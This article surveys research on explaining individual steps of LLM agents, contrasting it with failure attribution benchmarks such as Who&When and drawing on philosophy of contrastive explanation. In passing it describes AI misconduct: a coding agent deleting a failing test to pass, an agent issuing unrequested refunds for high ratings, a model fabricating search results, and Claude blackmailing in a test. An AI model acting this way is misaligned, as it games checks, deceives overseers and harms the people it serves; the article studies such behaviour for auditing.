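# Explaining why an AI agent took a particular step, and how this differs from diagnosing a failure

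## What it means to explain one step an agent took

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, using tools and reading their results. Agents cancel reservations, update customer records and start payments, and the people who run or audit them often need to know why an agent took a particular step. Explaining a step differs from finding where a failed run went wrong, although the two overlap. Researchers have so far worked mostly on failures.

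*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a customer-service agent to illustrate how explaining a step differs from diagnosing a failure. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund. Nothing failed: no tool returned an error, the run finished normally, and the customer may well leave a good rating. But the refund still needs explaining, because the customer only wanted to know where the parcel was, and the shop has given money away. The cause lies in the agent's memory, a store of notes on earlier conversations. One entry records that past refunds earned high scores, and it influenced the agent more than the customer's question did. The example is invented and is not among the eight runs that Qian and colleagues went on to test.

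### How an agent runs

At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in detail for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine.

The program around the model, or harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt is a single text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the environment such as the current folder, and the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. These steps repeat until the model generates a message to the user without requesting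 another tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a README file. The model writes some reasoning and a call to the command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the prompt. The second prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the first.

The refund agent works the same way. Its prompt holds the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any entries the harness fetched from memory. The model reasons about these, calls the refund tool, reads the confirmation and writes a closing message. The trajectory is the full ordered record of this process, and each thing the agent does in it, such as a tool call or a message, is a step or action.

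A little notation helps from here on. Qian and colleagues write $o_t$ for what the agent receives at step $t$ (a tool result, a retrieved memory, or at the very start the instructions and the request) and $a_t$ for what it does. The history available to the agent at step $t$ is

$$H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this history:

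$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action given a history. Qian and colleagues use an equals sign in the second formula, but the sampling sign that *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) uses for the same relation is more exact. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same history can lead to a refund one time and a tracking update another.

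Agents often act differently when run again on the same input. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models the same 200 questions ten times each, with tools for searching, retrieving a text and submitting an answer. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four, and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used tools that always return the same result for the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. Across six models and 19 tasks, agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a mean similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical), but the inputs they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more (0.69). When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. Until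 that difference, the two runs had made the same calls and received the same results, so these are fairly direct cases of the same history leading to different actions. The models in both studies are at least a year old, and current ones may be more consistent.

Because an agent's steps are sampled, chance can be part of the explanation. Suppose the refund agent is put back at the same point a hundred times. If it issues a refund in 95 of those runs, something in its history makes the refund nearly certain and is worth identifying. If it issues a refund in only 4, chance is part of the explanation, and the remaining question is why the refund had more than a negligible probability.

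An agent can take the same step every time without that step being sensible. In Mehta's data, models were right more often on the questions where they behaved consistently, but on 5.5 to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent and wrong. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) therefore overstates the point somewhat when it treats consistency as independent of correctness because an agent can fail the same way every time.

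### Two questions about a run

Failure diagnosis starts from a failed run and looks for where it went wrong and which agent or error was responsible. Researchers call the automated task failure attribution, and they have built benchmarks for it since 2025. A common target is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Qian and colleagues compare the refund with a case of failure diagnosis in which an agent cannot confirm a booking because a tool returned a "service unavailable" error. Finding that error is enough to diagnose the booking failure, but the refund run contains no error to find.

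Action explanation is an account of what led an agent to take a given step, whatever the outcome of the run. The step may be harmful, odd or ordinary. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that even when a run succeeds, an auditor may want to know whether a tool call was necessary, whether the agent applied the company's policy, or where a number in a payment came from. A refusal can need explaining too, since an agent may decline a request because of a real danger or because of a stray phrase in a document.

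Both questions can apply to the same step. If the shop later counts the refund as a failure, a diagnosis would correctly identify the refund call as the decisive step, but the shop still wouldn't know whether to clean up the memory, rewrite the instructions or change the model.

"What led the agent to act" can mean more than one thing. Liu and colleagues look only at the visible history and ask which earlier parts the action was based on, which they distinguish from finding causes in the model's internal computation. For the refund, their answer would be "the memory entry about high scores". Someone studying the network would also ask why the model gave that entry so much weight. Either kind of answer has to be faithful, meaning that it must report what actually produced the action, not merely sound plausible. "The parcel was late, so the customer deserved compensation" is a plausible reason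 for the refund, but in the illustration it is false.

### Why a step is harder to explain than a prediction

Most methods for explaining AI systems were developed for single predictions. A model takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y = f(x)$, and the explanation scores each feature of the input by how much it moved the output, as the widely used tools SHAP and LIME do. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried both tools on an ordinary classification task and on runs from two agent benchmarks, one covering airline customer service and the other general assistant tasks. On the classification task, the tools gave stable rankings of the features (a rank correlation of 0.86). On the agent runs, they could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify which constraint the agent had broken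 in a particular failed run. Because that test concerned failures, it bears only indirectly on explaining ordinary steps. The paper's general argument applies to them more easily. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that explaining an agent's action means explaining why it took that action at that point, given its state and the alternatives it had. In their view, scores for a single step can help, but only alongside a record of that state and those alternatives, and with some way of joining the steps into one account.

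An agent's step is hard to explain partly because runs are long. Bolin notes that a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, point out that the part of the trajectory responsible for an action may lie many steps before it. Long runs also exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. When the text passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation. From then on $H_t$ is no longer the full trajectory, and an explanation has to be based on the context the model had when it acted.

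*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) points out that an agent's decision depends on the whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, and not only on the latest observation. Suppose the refund agent reads the memory entry, writes in its reasoning that quick refunds keep customers happy, and then issues the refund. The entry can influence the refund directly, because it is still in the history, and also through the sentence it led the agent to write. If an auditor deletes the entry but keeps the sentence, the refund may stay just as likely. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that the entry had no influence, even though the agent would not have written the sentence without it.

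That example also shows the agent writing part of its own input, which a classifier never does. When a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant's data came from outside the model, and an explanation can reasonably stop there. An explanation of an agent's step may lead back to a sentence the agent wrote three steps earlier, which needs explaining in turn, so whoever is explaining the step has to decide where to stop. Liu and colleagues stop at the point where the basis for the action first takes effect, which they call the source, and treat whatever carries it forward to the action as intermediate evidence. By that rule, the memory entry is the source of the refund, and the sentence about happy customers is intermediate evidence.

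### Where the question comes from

Researchers were studying how programs could explain their actions well before language models could act. In automated planning, a program uses an explicit model of what each action does to compute a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people might ask such a planner, starting with "Why did you do that?" The answer can be far from obvious. For example, one planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would have no room left to change its configuration during the evening peak. Fox and colleagues warned against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal". They also observed that people often ask the question because they would have done something else and want to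 know why the planner did not. Later work calls this a contrastive question, "why this action and not that one". For the refund agent, it would be "why a refund and not a tracking update?"

Planning had a great advantage because most planners chose deterministically and repeatably, by a mechanism that at least their programmers understood. None of this is true of an agent built on a language model. Explainable planning had its own workshop at the field's main conference by 2020, when the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* appeared.

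A parallel literature covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) separated the questions people ask about such an agent's action: why it chose the action, why it did not choose another, how the action affected the outcome, and what earlier behaviour would have led to a different choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described the field's goal as making clear how learning agents make sequences of decisions. A later survey with the same title (Saulières, 2025) covered more than 250 papers and sorted methods by what they explain: the agent's whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. Explaining a single step of a language-model agent belongs in the last group, but the techniques do not transfer directly, because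 the agents in that literature typically see a situation as a list of features with known ranges, whereas a language-model agent sees a long text, some of which it wrote itself.

For language models, the closest earlier work is input attribution, which tries to identify the passages of a prompt that produced a given answer. Some of the methods Qian and colleagues describe remove passages and measure how the answer changes. Others use signals from inside the model or Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Much of this work treats the prompt as an unordered set of documents, which suits question answering better than an agent's run, where each tool result prompts the next call.

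Work on explaining language-model agents grew quickly in 2025, and it began with explaining failures. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, reviewed literature from 2017 to 2025 and found little overlap between surveys of explanation methods, which dealt mostly with single outputs, and surveys of agents, which covered transparency only briefly. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, make the related criticism that developers built existing tools for analysing trajectories to find out why an agent failed, and that these tools do little to show an ordinary user how it reached a decision.

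In 2026 several groups took up the wider question of why an agent took a step, whether or not the run failed. Qian and colleagues proposed a method for scoring how much each part of an agent's history contributed to an action, in both failed and successful runs. Chen and colleagues assembled more than 1,300 trajectories in which the action to explain could be useful, unsafe or a refusal. *Model Incrimination* addresses intent, on the grounds that a worrying action may come from simple confusion and that behaviour alone does not show whether it did.

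These groups do not yet agree on what a correct explanation looks like. Chen and colleagues assign every behaviour exactly one primary cause, with a chain of contributing steps where needed, because they expect annotators to disagree more if asked for an unordered set of causes. Liu and colleagues object that one action can contain several decisions with different origins. In their example, an airline's agent decides to cancel a booking because of the airline's policy and the passenger's confirmation, but takes the booking number from the passenger's request. Liu and colleagues' argument seems stronger, at least for audits. A single primary cause is easier to score, but in this example it would leave out either the policy or the origin of the number, and an auditor might ask about either.

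## How failure diagnosis works and what it leaves unexplained

Failure diagnosis identifies the decisive step in a failed run and the agent responsible for it. Most of the research concerns systems in which several agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a checker, share a task and act one at a time. The final answer rarely shows which agent made the mistake, because later agents build on what earlier ones passed to them.

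### Defining the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive step by correction. Write $\tau$ for the trajectory, with $Z(\tau)=1$ if the run failed and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeded. Take a step $t$ at which an agent made a mistake, replace the action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue. Call the new trajectory $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds, and if several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

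$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step $t^*$.

Zhang and colleagues write that, after the correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would also repair every later mistake, so the decisive step would always be the first mistake in the run, even if the agents fixed it a moment later. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run unfold from the corrected step, which seems the more useful reading. Even so, an agent's steps are sampled, so the corrected run might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The formula does not account for a correction that raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%.

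Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rival definition based on inevitability. For them, the decisive step is the first one after which every possible continuation fails. If $C(\tau_{\le t})$ is the set of ways the run could continue after step $t$, and $\oplus$ joins a continuation to what has already happened, then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=1 \text{ for every } \tau'\in C(\tau_{\le t})\,\}.$$

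The two definitions can give different answers for the same run. In an invented example, modelled on a case that Chen, Wang and colleagues describe, three agents have to find out when a bridge opened.

1. The researcher opens a web page that gives the year as 1923.
2. The researcher reports the year as 1932.
3. The writer, who sees only this report, drafts an answer with 1932.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the draft with the web page, approves it.
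5. The system sends the answer.

Step 2 is the decisive step under the correction criterion. If the researcher had reported 1923, the draft would have been right and the run would have succeeded. Correcting the checker's approval at step 4 would also have saved the run, but step 2 comes earlier. Step 4 is the decisive step under the inevitability criterion, because the checker could still have caught the error until then. A developer would therefore work on the researcher under the first criterion and on the checker under the second.

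Correction seems better for finding where an error entered, and inevitability for finding which safeguard failed. But inevitability is hard to apply strictly, because a sampled model nearly always has some small chance of noticing an error at the last moment, so almost no failure is inevitable until the run ends. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which agent was responsible for catching the error, but that requires a judgement about roles.

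*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) marks every step, rather than a single one, that was an error given what came before it, that no later step corrected, and that contributed to the failure. One reason is that several errors often compound, so that no single correction would save the run. Another is that annotators usually cannot test a correction, since they have neither an ideal replacement action nor a way to rerun the system from that point. In the bridge example, this definition would probably cover both the researcher's report and the checker's approval.

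### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the particular question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

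Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion. The definition describes an experiment, but the labels are the experts' judgements of how it would have turned out.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o diagnose the runs by three procedures:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
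- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

In half of the tests, the model also received the correct answer to the original question. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model named the labelled step.

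| Procedure | Assembled teams, answer given | Assembled teams, no answer | Magentic-One, answer given | Magentic-One, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The four step-by-step figures average 14.2%, the paper's headline result. Reading everything at once was worse than guessing at finding the step on the shorter runs, yet it was best at naming the responsible agent (53.5% on average). Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging the agents requires seeing the whole conversation, but that a long log makes it hard to pick out one exact step. The weakness of step-by-step reading is that the model must decide whether a mistake matters before it has seen whether a later agent fixes it.

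The weak procedures were still somewhat useful. When the model read a whole run at once, it came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the diagnoses from all those runs, each procedure correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but it is not enough for someone investigating a single incident.

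### Results in late 2026

Accuracy on Who&When has since risen to around 50%. Some of the gain comes from better models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models without any special method. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of the runs from assembled teams and 35.7% of the Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8% and 35.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on Magentic-One, with 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, about half the benchmark, so Opus 4.8 probably beat Opus 5 on Magentic-One by only one run. Stronger models have come out since.

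Better procedures also helped a great deal. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, reached 50.0% on assembled teams and 32.8% on Magentic-One using GPT-4o without the correct answers. The best of Zhang and colleagues' three procedures had reached 16.6% and 8.8% with the same model and no answers. EMFA starts at the wrong final answer and follows the information backward through the steps that produced it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure. EMFA does not rerun anything, so the repair is untested.

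AgentRx (Barke and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). It then checks every step against them and gives the results, sorted by step, to a judge model, which therefore has less to work out from the raw log. In tests by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (*DeFA*, 2026), AgentRx found the right step in 35.9 to 39.7% of all 184 Who&When runs, depending on the model.

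Their own method, DeFA, did better. It maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. It reached 52.7% with GLM-5.2, 50.0% with Qwen3.8-Max and 48.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This may no longer be the best result. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) beat ten earlier methods using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but DeFA was not among the ten.

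Researchers can also read the diagnosing model's internal activity instead of asking it for an answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the runs from assembled teams, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. So a model's internal activity can contain information about where an error lies even when the model names the wrong step if asked.

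Another problem is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those recovery attempts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activity to address this, passing suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they drew on. With Qwen3.5-9B, the method reached 47.6% on assembled teams and 34.5% on Magentic-One when tested on half of the runs.

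Reported accuracy is much higher on artificial errors. The runs in Who&When Pro failed because researchers had inserted an error, and with GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 such runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% on Who&When Pro with a small program that learns word patterns from labelled failures. The same method reached only 27.1% when trained and tested on natural failures from TraceElephant, the benchmark of Chen, Wang and colleagues. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the natural runs are longer (about 27 candidate steps each, against 6) and there were far fewer of them to learn from. Still, accuracy on real failures is likely to be closer to the lower figures.

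### One run, several defensible diagnoses

All these scores assume that each failed run has one correct diagnosis. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that assumption. For the paper, three experienced AI engineers reviewed 289 runs and independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

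Analysts disagree partly because they have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. An analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will fault the step at which they start writing code, while one who thinks code was a reasonable start will look for the error elsewhere. Both diagnoses are defensible, and the log doesn't show which strategy was right.

However, the percentages probably overstate the disagreement about decisive steps, because the engineers could mark as many steps as they liked. One might list every error and another only the worst, even if they agreed on which was worst. Other evidence does suggest that decisive steps are hard to identify. Before discussing their labels, the annotators of TraceElephant reached an agreement of 0.64 on the decisive step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Wang and colleagues also judged that at least 21%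 of the Who&When runs cannot be reliably diagnosed from the published logs, which omit each agent's input.

In and colleagues also claim that the low scores of 2025 came from benchmarks that accept only one right answer, not from weak models. They ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how often it named them. These rankings agreed with the engineers' rankings far better than chance. On Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13, where 1 is perfect. But accuracy on Who&When rose from 14% to around 50% in a year and a half under the same single-answer format, so weak models and procedures must explain much of the early result. Some of the remaining errors may well be defensible diagnoses that the benchmark counts as wrong, and when a run is disputed, a ranked list of steps represents the disagreement better than a single step.

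### What a correct diagnosis leaves open

Even when everyone accepts a diagnosis, it may not explain why the agent took the faulty step. Deng and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table. At step 16, an assistant compared the rankings, left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and counted *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. The system answered five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the faulty step, matching the human label.

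That diagnosis is correct and useful, but it doesn't explain why the assistant skipped the tenth film. The table's layout may have made the rows easy to confuse, in which case the developer should change how the tool returns tables. The model may have relied on a ranking it remembered from training, in which case it needs an instruction to work only from the retrieved text. Or the error may be a slip that occurs once in fifty runs, and repeating the comparison would be enough.

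Sorting errors into types does not fill this gap. DeFA and RecordRoute also predict the type of error, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool parameter. The label "hallucination" describes what is wrong with a step but doesn't explain what led the agent to it. Who&When includes annotators' written reasons for why each run failed, but these don't explain why the agent acted as it did either.

Failure diagnosis explains a failure by identifying the step that caused it, while action explanation identifies what caused the step itself. Those causes lie in what the agent had read, its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and its training.

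This changes what counts as a test. To test a diagnosis, an investigator changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes, which means comparing $Z(\tau)$ with $Z(\tau^{(t)})$. To test an explanation, the investigator changes something that came before the action and checks whether the action changes. If $H_t$ is the history the agent had and $H_t'$ is the same history with, say, one memory entry removed, the comparison is between

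$$\pi(a_t \mid H_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(a_t \mid H_t').$$

This comparison does not use the outcome $Z$, so it works equally well for a successful run. The correction definition requires $Z(\tau)=1$, so under that definition a successful run has no decisive step.

Diagnosis also needs a standard of correctness, because someone has to decide what the agent should have done. An explanation uses an alternative action only for contrast, so the alternative doesn't have to be better. "Why a refund and not a tracking update?" has an answer even if the shop's managers disagree about which was right. The answer may be hard to find, but it depends on facts about the agent, not on anyone's view of good customer service.

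The table below separates the outcome of an action from its basis. The cancelled booking comes from the airline case in the previous section, and the other examples are invented.

| | Sound basis for the action | Unsound basis for the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | An agent cancels a booking because the airline's policy allows it and the passenger has confirmed. | An agent approves an expense claim because a note says that approvals earn high ratings. The claim happens to be valid. |
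| **Bad outcome** | An agent quotes a price from the shop's official list. The list is out of date, and the shop loses money. | An agent guesses an account number, and the payment goes to a stranger. |

Failure diagnosis deals only with bad outcomes, so nobody would diagnose the approved expense claim, even though the same note could lead the agent to approve an invalid claim the next day. The refund from the previous section would also go undiagnosed, as long as the shop counts that run as a success.

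The outdated price list causes a different difficulty. The agent acted correctly on the information it had, but quoting the right price would have prevented the loss, so someone who checked only whether a correction saves the run would blame the quote. Luo and colleagues guard against this by having the judge model assess each action against the information available at that step. An explanation of the quote would trace the price to the list, which is what the shop needs to fix.

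### Where the two tasks overlap

After a failure, diagnosis is often a sensible way to choose which step to explain. Few people would want an explanation for all 130 steps of a long run, and diagnosis saves a lot of work by narrowing them to a short list of suspicious ones.

The methods overlap as well. DeFA's map of which steps used which earlier results resembles action attribution, which scores each earlier part of the trajectory by how much it contributed to a step. The main difference is that DeFA then selects the connections that help explain the failure, whereas an investigator explaining an action would want everything that influenced it. Both tasks can also use reruns. Chen, Wang and colleagues restarted systems from candidate steps to check their diagnoses, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns could also test an explanation if the investigator changed what the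 agent had read instead of what it did.

Finding out why an agent acted can also change the diagnosis. In the bridge example, suppose the tool for reading web pages had garbled the date, so that the researcher received 1932. The researcher would then have reported what it was given, and the fault would lie with the tool. This is one reason why records of each agent's inputs also matter for diagnosis. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the inputs and the system description from their logs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

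People use the word "forensic" for both tasks, which can hide the difference between them. In work on failures, forensic analysis usually means searching a log to locate an error. In "model forensics", investigators look for the motive behind an action, meaning a simple factor, such as avoiding effort, that helps predict a model's behavior across many situations. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. An investigator who only wants to locate the error can stop after finding the deletion. An investigator doing model forensics would then ask whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or was avoiding the work of fixing the program.

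## Stating the question and keeping the records

"Why did it do that?" can be several different questions about the same action. In the cancelled flight reservation that Liu and colleagues describe, the decision to cancel and the reservation number had different origins, so an auditor has to specify which one the question is about. The decision traces back to a policy rule on the number of passengers, through two later steps in which the decision took shape and the passenger confirmed it. The reservation number came from the passenger's request.

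The airline needs to trace the booking number if the agent cancelled the wrong booking, and look at the policy if the booking didn't qualify for cancellation.

### Why this and not that

Even "why did the agent cancel?" leaves something open, because it does not mention what the agent might have done instead. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen discussed the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" in this light. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he picked the apple over the other fruit in the garden. Van Fraassen represented a request for an explanation as

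$$Q = \langle P, X, R \rangle,$$

where $P$ is the event, $X$ is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, and $R$ fixes which sort of factor counts as an answer. People usually leave $X$ and $R$ unstated and rely on the listener to guess them.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on philosophy and cognitive science to argue that people always explain why an event happened instead of some alternative, even when they don't mention one. He calls the alternative the foil and reserves "counterfactual" for the case in which the cause was absent. For the refund agent, the foil is a tracking update, and the counterfactual is the same conversation without the memory entry about high scores.

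Changing the foil can change the answer. Suppose the refund agent has three options, and an investigator estimates how often it takes each one with and without the memory entry. The numbers are invented.

| | Full refund | Partial refund | Tracking update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory entry | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Without the memory entry | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Without the entry, a full refund is less than a third as likely as a tracking update. With it, a full refund is six times as likely. The entry therefore explains why the agent issued a refund and not a tracking update. But a full refund is twice as likely as a partial one in both rows, so the entry does not explain why the customer got all the money back. The reason for that might be a refund tool that fills in the full price by default. If $a$ is the action, $b$ the foil and $H_t'$ the history without the entry, the investigator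 is comparing

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid H_t)}{\pi(b \mid H_t)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\pi(a \mid H_t')}{\pi(b \mid H_t')}.$$

Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that an explanation of a contrast has to cite a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year and not in others, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India had one and other countries did not. Some real causes don't explain the contrast. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 partly because he had good friends there, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so that doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Likewise, "the parcel was late" doesn't answer "why a refund and not a tracking update?", since a late parcel would have been just as good a reason to send a tracking update.

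Lipton acknowledged that two real cases seldom differ in only one way. He thought the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the event did not happen. Nobody can observe such a world, so people compare Smith, who fell ill, with Jones, who didn't. People investigating an AI agent can get closer to the ideal, because they can often return the agent to the same point in its history, change one thing and see what it does.

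Some questions about why one thing happened rather than another have no answer. Van Fraassen's example was paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that most of them never get. If a mother asks why one of her sons has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But there is no answer to why he got paresis and the other members of his club didn't if they all had untreated syphilis too. Similarly, when two runs of the refund agent share a history and then differ only because of sampling, there is no answer to why one run took a step and the other didn't.

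### Five kinds of answer

Two people can agree on the event and the foil and still want different kinds of answer. $R$ stands for the kind of answer wanted. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks why the porch light is on, and his son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The father probably wanted to hear that the family was expecting company. But if they had been rewiring the house, the son's reply would have been the useful one.

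The question of why an agent took a step has at least five kinds of answer. The table gives an example of each for the coding agent that deletes a failing test, where the question is "why delete the test and not fix the program?" The details are invented.

| Kind of answer | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| What in the input mattered | An instruction to finish only when every test passes, and a third report of the same failure |
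| What reason the agent gave | "This test is out of date." |
| What motive it acted on | Avoiding the work of fixing the program |
| What computation produced the action | Activity inside the network that raised the probability of the delete command |
| What in training made it likely | Rewards for passing tests, which the model also received when it had removed the failing ones |

Most of these answers can be true together, and they call for different remedies. The user could reword the instruction, while only the developer could change the rewards. The answers also differ in what they hold fixed. An investigator studying the input gives the same model different texts, while one studying training would give the same text to differently trained models. Similarly, a town planner who blames a fatal car crash on the shrubs at the bend takes the bad brakes as given, and a mechanic who blames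 the brakes does the reverse.

The agent's own reason needs the most care, because a log can prove that the agent gave it without proving that it is true. Philosophers have the same problem with people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that people often have many reasons for what they did but acted on only one of them. Davidson concluded that explaining an action by a reason is a form of causal explanation, since only causation could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the others. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) describes his primary reasons as a favourable attitude towards something and a suitably related belief, which together cause the action.

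Davidson's criterion also applies to the deleted test file. The file may have been out of date, and that might have been a good reason to delete it. But if the agent would have deleted an up-to-date test file just as readily, its stated reason justified the deletion without explaining it. In the terms used for language models, the explanation was plausible but not faithful.

### Whether models have motives

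Davidson was writing about people, who have wants and beliefs. It is less clear what it means for a language model to want to avoid work. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offers one approach. It examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, which became known as taking the intentional stance. Dennett contrasted this with two other stances, described briefly in *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University. Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its actual state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance predicts it from how the system was designed, often without looking inside. Under the intentional stance, an investigator may say that an agent wanted to avoid work if saying so helps predict what the agent does.

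Such ascriptions can fit the behaviour and still be wrong. In one test, Anthropic inserted fake defamatory content about itself into Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model responded by making up different results, which looked like deception. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had apparently taken the inserted text for a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). The model had been trained to ignore such instructions.

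Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher, has a more basic doubt about whether models have coherent, human-like motives at all. A model may have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another. One circuit, a group of connected parts in the network, may drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Developers train a chat model to play a character, the Assistant, and Lindsey points out that factors in the underlying model may shape what the Assistant does without the Assistant being aware of them. If Claude blackmails someone in a test, it does not obviously follow that the Assistant is unethical in general.

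Researchers in model forensics avoid much of this difficulty by defining a motive as only a simple factor that helps predict behaviour. Avoiding effort would count as a motive if the coding agent deleted fewer tests when the program was easy to fix and also skipped tedious work in unrelated tasks. This motive would not need to be a single wish located somewhere in the network.

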